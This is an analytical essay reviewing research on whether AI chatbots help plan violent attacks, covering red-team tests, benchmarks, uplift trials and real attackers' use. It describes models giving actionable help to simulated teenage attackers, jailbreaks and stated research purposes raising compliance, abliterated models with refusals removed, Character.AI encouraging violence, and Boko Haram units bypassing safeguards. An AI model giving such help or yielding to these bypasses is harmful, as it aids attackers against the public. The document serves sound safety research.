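According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested 18 scenarios on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The scenarios reflected real kinds of attack in the United States and the EU, such as school shootings and knife attacks, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously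 Helpful*.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that each conversation had four messages. The first two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and the last two asked for practical help. The researchers ran every combination twice and collected 720 answers. That total is consistent with counting only the answers to the requests for help (ten chatbots × 18 scenarios × two requests × two runs), or 72 per chatbot.

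Many of the requests for help would have been innocent on their own, since people look up school buildings and knife shops for ordinary reasons. The study therefore mainly measured whether a chatbot connects a request with what the user said earlier in the conversation. In one refusal that Gizmodo quotes, Claude gave the pattern of the user's earlier questions as its reason. But a chatbot that refused every question about knives would also have scored well, and only a matching set of innocent conversations could distinguish it from one that considers the earlier messages.

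The researchers counted an answer as help if it was "actionable". Kaun says this covered where to buy weapons near a given place, which weapons do the most harm, and the layout of schools and political offices. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, they also recorded whether the chatbot discouraged the user, meaning it recognised the violent intent and warned about safety, morality or the law.

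"Actionable" is a lower standard than GAO's "viable", which applied to a whole plan. A shop's address is actionable, but it's also on any online map. Overall, chatbots helped about 75% of the time and discouraged violence 12% of the time, which is good evidence that they missed warning signs but poor evidence that users learned anything they couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

### Large differences between chatbots

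Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity, which is built around web search, helped every time, and Meta AI helped 97% of the time. The other two, Claude and My AI, refused 68% of requests (49 of 72) and 54%, respectively. Even if those two helped whenever they didn't refuse, the other eight must have helped at least 84% of the time, on average, for the overall average to reach 75%.

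Discouragement was even more uneven across the chatbots. Engadget reported that Claude discouraged the user in 76% of cases, or about 55 of its 72 answers. All ten chatbots together did so in 12% of 720 answers, or about 86, so Claude accounted for nearly two thirds of the total, and the other nine discouraged the user in only about 5% of their answers. Claude also discouraged the user more often than it refused, so it must have done so without fully refusing in at least five or six answers. Character.AI, by contrast, actively encouraged violence seven times.

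With 72 answers, Claude's refusal rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because the answers came in pairs from the same conversations and the researchers repeated each conversation. Claude ranked above My AI by ten refusals, which could be luck, but its lead over Perplexity was too large to be luck.

My AI's result is odd because Gizmodo describes the chatbot as little more than a Snapchat-branded version of ChatGPT, which was among the eight that usually helped. If that description is right, the instructions and filters a company puts around a model can matter about as much as the model, and some of the companies with poor results could improve quickly without training a new one.

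Claude's result shows that much better performance was possible with the technology of late 2025. But even Claude, the best performer, was far from reliable. It failed to refuse nearly a third of the requests, which came from users who said they were 13 and had just hinted at violence.

### What the companies changed

Meta told CNN it had taken steps "to fix the issue identified", and Microsoft also reported a fix. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. Character.AI pointed to its "prominent disclaimers", which is a weak answer to a finding that its chatbot had encouraged violence.

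A newer model isn't necessarily safer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, CCDH tested it with questions about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. By Kaun's figures, 53% of its answers were harmful, compared with 43% for the previous model. Google and OpenAI may well have improved their answers about violence since then, but someone would have to repeat the 18 scenarios to find out.

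The group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT again in November 2026, once more using simulated children who asked about self-harm and similar subjects. It judged 41% of the answers harmful, and double that share, 82%, when its researchers used simple ways around the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Those rates don't show how often ChatGPT would help plan an attack. But they provide a comparison between plain and jailbroken requests on the same platform, which CIS left out of its published account.

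### Tech Against Terrorism's 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism advises technology companies and governments on terrorist use of the internet. It funded its own benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and published the first results on 1 July 2026. It also offers developers help with this kind of testing, so it has some interest in showing that they need it.

The organisation tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, from American, Chinese, French, Canadian and Emirati developers. It collected almost 2,500 answers, or about 92 per model. Each question was a single message in English. The testers sent no follow-ups, used no jailbreaks and took a refusal as final.

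The models fully refused 57% of the questions. For another 15%, they opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the material, which Tech Against Terrorism calls "hedged compliance". A grader who read only the first sentence of each answer would have counted these as refusals and put the refusal rate at 72%.

About a third of all answers gave what the organisation considers usable uplift. If the full refusals gave none, roughly three quarters of the remaining answers gave some. The rest were presumably too vague or too close to what a web search would find.

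Refusals depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives or buying guns, which is consistent with CCDH's findings on similar questions. They also complied with roughly two thirds of requests for help with planning, secrecy and the use of automated tools. If the questions were spread evenly, the test collected nearly 100 answers for each of its 26 kinds of misuse, enough to make the contrast with explosives convincing.

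This is probably because models learn to refuse from examples. Developers think of bombs when they write examples of dangerous requests, and a question about explosives often looks dangerous whoever asks it. But a planning question looks much like one about a school trip or a building project. In CIS's results, therefore, a jailbreak that gets answers about explosives has probably overcome a real barrier, while one that gets help with the logistics of an attack may have overcome very little.

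The user's stated purpose also made a large difference. The models complied 17% of the time when a request stated an openly harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when a request with the same technical content stated a research purpose. Both figures probably leave out hedged compliance. Otherwise, since 43% of all answers weren't full refusals, the models would have to have helped more often when no purpose was stated than when the purpose was research.

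Tech Against Terrorism treats the jump from 17% to 42% as a failure of safeguards, and it mostly is, because a model can't check who is asking. But some people who say they are researchers really are, and a model that ignored stated purposes would have to either refuse them too or answer everybody. The organisation considered every question in the benchmark harmful, so a model that refused everything would have ranked first. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, but the ranking doesn't measure whether they are useful to legitimate researchers.

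### The comparison with web searches

CIS and GAO had no baseline to compare their chatbots' answers with, but Tech Against Terrorism built one into its grading. For each question, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found from public sources in a similar amount of time. Graders then scored how far the model's answer went beyond those results. For the most dangerous materials, they also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer wouldn't be helpful.

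On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the searches had found. Nine gave material that the graders considered technically accurate and usable.

This is evidence against the view that chatbots only repeat what anyone can look up, but its strength depends on how well the software searched. A skilled person who follows references, reads old manuals and asks on forums might find more than an automated search does, in which case the benchmark would overstate what the models added. A single answer was enough to put a model among the 15, so the count measures how many models can fail in this way, not how often they do. The method also only compares two texts, while uplift in the full sense depends on what a person manages to do with them.

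Grading the answers involves judgement. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, recently tested how 11 chatbots respond to users who may be drifting towards extremism, a related problem. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that its human judges disagreed about where harm begins, so a chatbot failed a conversation only when most of the judges failed it. Attack planning leaves less room for disagreement, but whether an answer is "usable" is still a matter of opinion, and in this case the organisation that wrote the questions also graded the answers.

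### Models with their safeguards removed

Two of the 27 models were "abliterated" versions of open-weight models, meaning someone had altered the weights to remove the ability to refuse. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Third parties had made both versions and posted them online for anyone to download.

Including the altered models makes sense because attackers can get them, but they raise the averages. To show how ordinary models behave, the table estimates the averages without them. The estimates assume that every model got the same number of questions and that the altered models complied at about the same rate whatever the stated purpose.

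| | All 27 models | The 25 with safeguards intact (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 57% | 61% |
| Complied, harmful purpose stated | 17% | 11% |
| Complied, research purpose stated | 42% | 38% |
| Usable uplift | About a third | At least 28% |

The main results hold, but the figure for openly harmful requests falls by about a third. The effect of the stated purpose grows. Among intact models, stating a research purpose more than tripled compliance.

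Even the adjusted averages don't describe what most people use. Every model counts equally, whether it has hundreds of millions of users or a few thousand, and only four of the 27 were closed, meaning people can use them only through a company's service. CCDH's ten chatbots are a much better sample of what teenagers have on their phones. Tech Against Terrorism says that being open or closed "was not the dividing line". Its ranking partly supports this, with Falcon3 near the top and two models from the French company Mistral near the bottom, but four closed models are too few to settle the question.

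The organisation also calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor". That is fair with respect to effort, because someone who asks again after a refusal, as GAO's investigators did, will get more help than someone who gives up. But the averages are not a floor in general. More questions about explosives and fewer about planning would have raised the refusal rate, and a selection of models closer to what the public uses might have raised it too.

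The average hardly matters for a determined attacker, because he can try several models and use the one that helps most. It matters more for an impulsive person who asks whichever chatbot is already open.

### The October results

Tech Against Terrorism soon ran a much larger test, which put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, published on 9 October 2026. A model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100 overall.

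That strict standard is reasonable for this subject, but it makes the result easy to misread. Suppose a model faces 100 requests about mass-casualty attacks and has a 1% chance of answering each one fully. It has about a 63% chance of giving at least one such answer and therefore failing. So 60% of models could fail even if most of them refuse nearly every request. Because this figure counts models rather than answers, it can't be compared with the "third of answers" from July to show a trend.

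The October run also included models with their safeguards removed. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a good home computer, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after its safeguards were removed by abliteration. The Turkish agency says three in five of the altered models failed, whereas CBS News, its source, gives that rate for all the models tested. CBS is probably right. Still, including more altered models in a sample raises its failure rate.

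The Llama result is the clearest finding in either round, because it compares two forms of the same model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, but people can still run it in either form, so the usual objection to old tests, that companies have since replaced their models, is weak here.

What outsiders know about the newer closed models depends partly on what the companies publish about their own testing. In August, GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, looked at several system cards, the documents in which a company reports how it tested a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the forbidden content it measures, and Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a scenario in which testers tried to make the models misbehave. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has nothing similar. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in those cards,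 so a reader can't tell whether the tests covered planning an attack or only propaganda.

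## Does a chatbot give an attacker more than a web search?

A chatbot probably gives an attacker more than a web search does, but nobody knows how much more. No one appears to have published a controlled trial comparing people who plan a conventional attack with a chatbot to people who plan one with only a search engine. The closest trials cover weapons of mass destruction, laboratory biology and computer hacking. In most of them, AI helped novices get started and get further, but did not clearly help more of them finish.

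### "It was all public anyway"

The usual objection to tests like those by the Center for Internet Security (CIS) is that the chatbots revealed nothing new. CIS accepts that ordinary research would probably have found the same material. Neves, research manager at the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, told the German broadcaster DW that much of the discussion has been about whether AI provides anything a person couldn't get otherwise, and asked, "Does that qualitatively make a difference?"

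A chatbot can give an attacker more than a web search, because people can't always find or use information that is public. Tax law is public, for example, but people still pay accountants to explain how it applies to them. The fact that information is already online rules out uplift only if the would-be attacker would have found the right pages, told the good ones from the bad, understood them and fitted them together. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, accepts that much of the information is already online, but argues that AI adds the ability to organise and personalise it, and to help users work through problems as they arise.

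This reply shows that a chatbot gives some help, but not how much. Attackers already had search engines and online forums, which also gather and explain information. Four kinds of uplift are worth separating: new facts, saved time, corrected mistakes and encouragement.

A chatbot could give an attacker facts they would not have found otherwise, or help them find the same facts sooner. The objection that the information is already available through a web search addresses the first kind of help but not the second. It is mostly right about the first, although Tech Against Terrorism's graders found some answers that went beyond their web searches.

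A chatbot that reads an attacker's whole plan may point out a mistake he didn't know he had made, and so give him a public fact he would have had no reason to search for. It may also add errors of its own, as GAO's investigators found when they visited the sites. Correction helps beginners most, because they make the most mistakes. But CSIS notes that many attacks by untrained people fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and advice can do only so much about those problems.

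A chatbot that praises an idea might keep a person going who would otherwise have dropped it, and one that objects might do the reverse. The experiments closest to this question come from a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska. In *AI Made Me Do It?*, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues asked 180 people recruited online to devise a prank against a fictional rival team, with five minutes to prepare using a chatbot, a talking avatar or a plain digital notebook. The people with only a notebook had the most harmful ideas. Among those with the chatbot, however, participants who used it to evaluate ideas produced more harmful ones.

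The safeguards may explain why AI made the pranks milder. Hunter and Elson (2025), in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, found that an AI tool with ethical constraints suppressed harmful ideas, and concluded that AI's effect depends on how far such constraints limit it. If so, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot may lose its moderating influence. d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity*, studied people who handed harmful planning over to an AI system that acts on its own. How willing they were to act on its output depended heavily on whether it had behaved as they expected. We may learn little about people who want to kill by studying people willing to embarrass a rival team.

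### The argument from affordances

In May 2026, three researchers at Coventry University made a detailed sceptical case in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They started from the idea of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment lets an animal or person do. A tree, for example, can be an escape route, a source of food or a lookout. Its affordances depend on the animal as well as the tree, since an animal that can't climb can't escape up it.

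A list of a chatbot's features isn't enough to determine what a terrorist can do with it. Some uses are hidden until somebody discovers them. Other apparent uses are false affordances, where the tool seems to offer help that it can't deliver, such as a confident but wrong answer about how to do something.

The researchers then took two existing checklists of what makes a technology attractive to violent groups, with 19 items between them, and reduced them to three tests. They acknowledged that nobody has validated either checklist against real cases.

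The first test, capability, covers what the technology can do and what users believe it can do. The researchers accepted that generative AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient. But terrorists have been able to study targets from their laptops for years, so the researchers thought AI mainly helps them make better use of information that was already available. They found many scenarios in which a chatbot helps someone invent a new method of attack, but little evidence that anyone has done this.

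Availability is how easily terrorists can get and use the technology. Generative AI easily meets this criterion because the tools are cheap or free and need little skill. The researchers' main reservation was about places with few internet users, such as Chad, where only 13% of people were online in 2025.

Effect is what the technology achieves, physically and in people's minds. They expected little change here soon, because extra propaganda has to compete for attention with everything else AI now produces, and most people resist persuasion anyway.

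They concluded that generative AI makes attackers more efficient rather than giving them new capabilities, and that analysts often overstate the danger. Their historical evidence is fairly strong. Politicians warned for years about terrorists with cyberweapons, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and attackers turned to knives and vehicles instead.

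The case that AI has little effect is weaker for planning than for propaganda. The discussion of effect is almost entirely about persuading an audience. One of its points, that jihadist groups may lose legitimacy with their followers if they rely on AI, doesn't apply to someone planning an attack alone. The researchers called the use of AI for research and reconnaissance "curiously under-researched". They cited a systematic review of 28 studies in which only one discussed the benefit to terrorists of easier access to information, and only in passing. Because so few people have studied the question, "limited evidence" is a poor reason to think the effect is small.

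Another reply to the sceptics starts from their own premise that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. A chatbot has all of those qualities except, perhaps, reliability. If attackers usually want the most convenient tool rather than the most advanced one, the efficiency that sceptics play down is what would attract them to a chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, take a position between the two camps. They expect AI to make the likelier scenarios, including operational planning, only moderately worse, but warn that small efficiencies can add up to large effects over time.

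I think the reply succeeds in showing that attackers will use chatbots, and is less convincing on how much difference this will make.

Attackers also prefer cheap and simple methods. By CSIS's count, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Someone who picks up a knife or already owns a gun needs little research, while someone who wants to disable part of a power grid needs a great deal. Uplift should therefore be largest for the attacks that need the most study, which are a minority.

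Broekaert and Clarke distinguish explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. The Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined in quality towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because many of its skilled engineers had died. Chatbots are good at providing explicit knowledge. They may also help with some tacit knowledge by answering questions as problems arise, but reading their answers doesn't give anyone practice.

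### The Nebraska study of maps and public data

One 2026 study, from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), dealt directly with planning attacks on infrastructure. NCITE is the Nebraska centre that also ran the prank experiments, and the US Department of Homeland Security funded the study. Elle Ward, Austin Doctor and Ryan Vilter examined what people with different levels of technical skill could learn about critical infrastructure from free mapping tools, public datasets and generative AI. They published it through Tearline, a platform of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US government.

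Even low-skill users could identify a facility's basic characteristics from free satellite imagery, according to the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Plotting an Attack on Infrastructure Used to Require a Team* (2026). When the same users also used generative AI, they drew more sophisticated conclusions and produced more advanced planning scenarios than the researchers would expect from people without specialised training. Ward said AI now lets a person with a laptop and public data do work that used to take special training.

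The two stages are useful because they separate what the maps contributed from what the AI added. The first stage supports the public-information objection, since users learned something about the sites without any AI. The second supports the reply to it, because the AI helped users interpret material they already had.

But the study compared the second-stage results with what untrained people would "typically" be expected to manage, not with a control group. People also tend to understand a site better the second time they study it, with or without AI. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's account doesn't give the number of participants or a measure of the improvement. The university also says that an attacker once needed "weeks of surveillance" and a team of specialists, but the study did not test this claim about the past, which is similar to GAO's "weeks or months". And a more advanced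 scenario would not necessarily work.

### What controlled trials have found

The controlled trial closest to conventional attack planning came from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited non-experts. Most had to have taken at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story and a scenario meant to cause at least 100 casualties, then wrote a plan. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written them.

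The participants worked in three groups. One planned with only public tools, such as a search engine. Another had the AI model from the start. The third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. The researchers could therefore measure how much AI helps someone write a plan from scratch separately from how much it helps someone improve an existing one, which is close to correcting mistakes.

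Some of the AI-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift (a statistically significant improvement large enough to matter) only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-looking answers in a field without measurably improving how well novices plan in it. This is a reason for caution about CIS's result, which was also a judgement about answers.

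Nobody revised a plan without AI, because the people who never got it did not come back for a second day. Some of any improvement in the revised plans could therefore have come from having another day to think. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem.

Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by RAND, a US research organisation, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the AI models of summer 2023 and others without. The trial found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. However, a trial with 15 teams can detect only a large effect, and those models are now very old.

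In trials on legitimate biology, the effect of AI varied with the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting procedures of the kind used to make a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without. Only nine people completed it, so the data are compatible with any effect from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to raising it 2.6 times.

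Other results from the laboratory were more favourable to AI. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at one of the tasks about six days sooner. On another task, people with AI requested their first materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

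Hong and colleagues also asked participants how useful they thought AI was. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with it became less convinced that it had. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of time saved, even from experts, when they haven't measured it.

Because planning an attack is mostly written work, AI may help with it much as it helped with written problems, where the gain was large. Its effect on completed attacks, which depend less on written work, may be closer to the uncertain result in the laboratory.

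The best evidence on persistence comes from hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, had 157 people, half of them with AI, attempt three simulated attacks. Completion rates with and without AI generally did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

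AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, although this difference could be due to chance. Safeguards slowed some people down. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up prompts.

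These hands-on trials used models from 2025, and their results may already be out of date. RAND's June 2026 follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI systems of April 2026 make hacking far more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack itself because every step takes place on a computer. It can't do that for most physical attacks, so they may not have become similarly easier to carry out. Still, a null result from 2025 doesn't show that the models people use now give attackers no extra help.

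### Days saved and people who give up

Suppose an attack takes 70 days to prepare, including 14 days of research, and AI cuts the research to one day. Research time falls by 93%, but total preparation time falls by only 19%, from 70 days to 57, because the other stages still take 56 days.

Those two weeks might still matter, because the police would have less time to notice him. If he had a 1% chance of being detected each day, he would go undetected for 70 days about 49% of the time and for 57 days about 56% of the time. The true gain is probably smaller, because AI shortens the time he spends reading at home, which is less conspicuous than buying materials or visiting a site.

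Suppose that of every 100 people who start thinking about such an attack, 80 used to give up at the research stage because it was slow, confusing or dull. If only 40 give up with AI, the number who continue triples, from 20 to 60. This increase could not be predicted from the length of preparation, because it depends on why people were giving up. If all 80 had stopped because they lost their nerve or found a job, faster research would have kept none of them going.

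Tripling the number who continue would triple the number of attacks only if the newcomers were as capable as the rest. If one in ten of the original 20 eventually carries out an attack, there are two attacks. If the 40 newcomers succeed at the same rate, the total is six. But two weeks of reading would have stopped these newcomers, and the later stages are harder. If only one in 50 of them succeeds, they add 0.8 attacks on average, and the total rises from 2 to 2.8, or by 40%. That would still be a serious increase, about twice the 19% that somebody might take as a measure of the danger.

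The numbers are invented, but they show why studies that seem to disagree about uplift may be measuring different things.

| Kind of study | What it measures | What it contributes to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak tests by CIS and GAO | Whether a platform can be made to answer | Shows that AI could help with the research, but not how many days it saves |
| Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web searches | Whether an answer goes beyond what a search finds | Identifies new facts, but counts neither days nor people |
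| Trials of written work by Zhang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues | How good people's answers or plans are with and without AI | Bears on how many of those who continue might succeed |
| Hands-on trials by Hong and colleagues and Aguirre and colleagues | How far and how fast people get | Could replace the 14 days and the one day with real figures, and gives hints about giving up |

The limited evidence on whether AI makes people less likely to give up is mixed. In the laboratory, people with AI were more likely to start each task. But 13 of the 77 people with AI left the study early or missed too many sessions, compared with 12 of the 76 without it, so AI did not noticeably keep people coming back. Volunteers in a summer study also have little in common with someone deciding whether to go through with an attack, because they did not choose the goal and risk nothing by continuing.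 To replace the 80 and the 40 with real figures, researchers would need to find people who considered an attack and dropped the idea, most of whom never come to anyone's attention.

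## Have attackers used chatbots to plan violence?

Yes, police, prosecutors and AI companies have described enough cases since the start of 2025 to establish that some attackers consult chatbots. Attacks that clearly depended on the answers are much harder to find. In the cases with the most public detail, the attacker already had military training, a collaborator or access to a gun, or chose a method that takes almost no research.

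Such cases are also the right evidence for CIS's forecast that criminals are "highly likely" to make increasing use of generative AI.

### Five attacks by individuals

The table gives the deaths in each attack, leaving out the attacker, and the use of AI that somebody has publicly described.

| Attack | Deaths | Reported use of AI | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybertruck explosion, Las Vegas, January 2025 | 0 | Questions about explosives | Las Vegas police |
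| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | 2 | Questions about weapons and timing | Florida's attorney general |
| Fertility clinic bombing, Palm Springs, May 2025 | 0 | Questions about explosives | Federal investigators |
| School stabbing, Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | 0 | Help with a manifesto | Press reports |
| Shootings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | 8 | Conversations that led to a ban | OpenAI |

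Police described the Las Vegas explosion as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion piece by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given the man information already available online and had warned him against doing harm. The police and OpenAI agree that ChatGPT answered his questions, and neither described a jailbreak. He was a serving special forces soldier, so he probably needed the help less than most people would.

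In Palm Springs the bomber died in the blast, and federal prosecutors charged a second man with supplying him with materials. In a sworn statement for that case, an FBI agent cited records from an unnamed AI chat program as evidence that the bomber had looked for information about explosives. No court tested the statement, because the accused supplier died in custody about three weeks after his arrest. The agent also alleged that the two men had experimented together at the bomber's home months before the blast. If that is true, the bomber had in-person help from a partner, and the chatbot at most supplemented it.

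Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the student charged with the Florida shooting. OpenAI said the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged violence. Both could be right, since ordinary-looking answers could still have served as advice. A student who asks about guns one day and campus life another may never trigger a safeguard, so he would not need to bypass one. The shooting was on the accused's own campus, and police said the gun had belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. Someone in that position could have carried out a shooting without a chatbot, though its answers might have affected details such as the timing.

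DW reported that the 16-year-old Pirkkala attacker wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates. A manifesto justifies an attack but isn't needed to carry one out. Writing it with an agreeable chatbot might have strengthened his resolve, but the manifesto's existence doesn't prove that. A stabbing at one's own school also requires almost no technical advice.

Tumbler Ridge was the deadliest of the five attacks, and the chatbot's part in it is the least clear. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier but had not alerted the police, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. Breaking Defense says only that the attacker "allegedly consulted ChatGPT". The ban is good evidence that OpenAI found something alarming in the conversations, but not that ChatGPT gave useful answers or that anything it wrote in mid-2025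 affected the attack the following February.

None of these accounts describes a jailbreak. This is consistent with CCDH's tests, in which researchers posing as violent teenagers got practical help from most chatbots just by asking. Some real attackers may therefore never have encountered the safeguards that CIS and GAO set out to defeat in their own tests.

### Boko Haram's AI units

In 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews the UK's terrorism laws, expected that attackers' gains from generative AI "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups, Computer Weekly reported. The most detailed evidence since then concerns an organised group.

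On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They came from both rival factions, one of which belongs to Islamic State's network. ADF Magazine says they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

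The former members told Juelich that each faction had set up units to work with AI. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The units asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek questions and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to send questions up the chain of command. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State supplied paid subscriptions and laptops. They also ran training sessions, one of which drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters.

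The questions covered attack plans, weapons repair, explosives and reviews of what had gone wrong in battle. Some seemed harmless. Fighters asked how to jump trenches on motorcycles, for instance, and then practised until they could. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that such requests are not necessarily sinister, but that safeguards should have stopped the questions about explosives "and they haven't". The chatbots sometimes refused, but trained users bypassed the safeguards, and one interviewee called the restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive".

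Before this study, outsiders had mostly inferred jihadists' use of AI from what the groups posted online. CSIS cautions that people who write about the subject often imagine the worst case instead of describing what terrorists have done. In Juelich's interviews, people who were there describe actual use at length. The interviews also fill part of the gap in research on planning that the Coventry University sceptics had pointed out two months earlier.

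Former fighters may misremember, exaggerate, or tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear, and Juelich could not watch them use the tools. The evidence that they used them is still fairly strong, because members of two warring factions described similar units and training, and Juelich had spent almost a decade studying the subject and earning people's trust. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026).

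The fighters' claims about results need more caution. One former fighter said that his faction had sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, then learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. But after such losses, commanders have good reason to try smaller units even without advice from AI. Others said that their bombs became more powerful after a chatbot advised them. This is the most worrying claim in the study, and it may be true. But the chatbots arrived together with foreign trainers from a network that has long passed on weapons skills, and a fighter in a camp would have had trouble telling which had made the difference.

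HSToday says that Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI had made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But ASIS International quotes her report as describing complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The two accounts are consistent if the quoted passage means that several small improvements together, not AI by itself, made the operations possible. HSToday's account is safer to rely on because the interviews contain no comparison with what the factions would have done without AI.

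Researchers could test some of this against records of the fighting. If the accounts are right, attacks by the trained units should have become smaller, and the attackers should have lost fewer men, after the training began in about 2023, compared with attacks by units that had no access. Such a change would be better evidence than recollection, though researchers would still need to separate it from the effects of new drones, new trainers and a changing Nigerian army.

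Press accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. AFP reports that the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, with one man able to describe 2025, so Small Wars Journal probably confused the interview dates with the period studied. The chatbots described are therefore old. AI companies told the *New York Times* that their safeguards had improved significantly since then, ASIS International reported. Their models have also become much more capable, so it is hard to say whether a similar unit would get more or less help today.

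The former members described people typing questions, reading the answers and passing them to a commander, who made the decisions. Small Wars Journal therefore goes too far when it concludes that AI is "automating" terrorist groups' planning and decisions. It is also unclear how far the practice has spread. Juelich thinks that similar training has "likely" reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills across its branches. This is a reasonable inference, but the interviews cover only one country.

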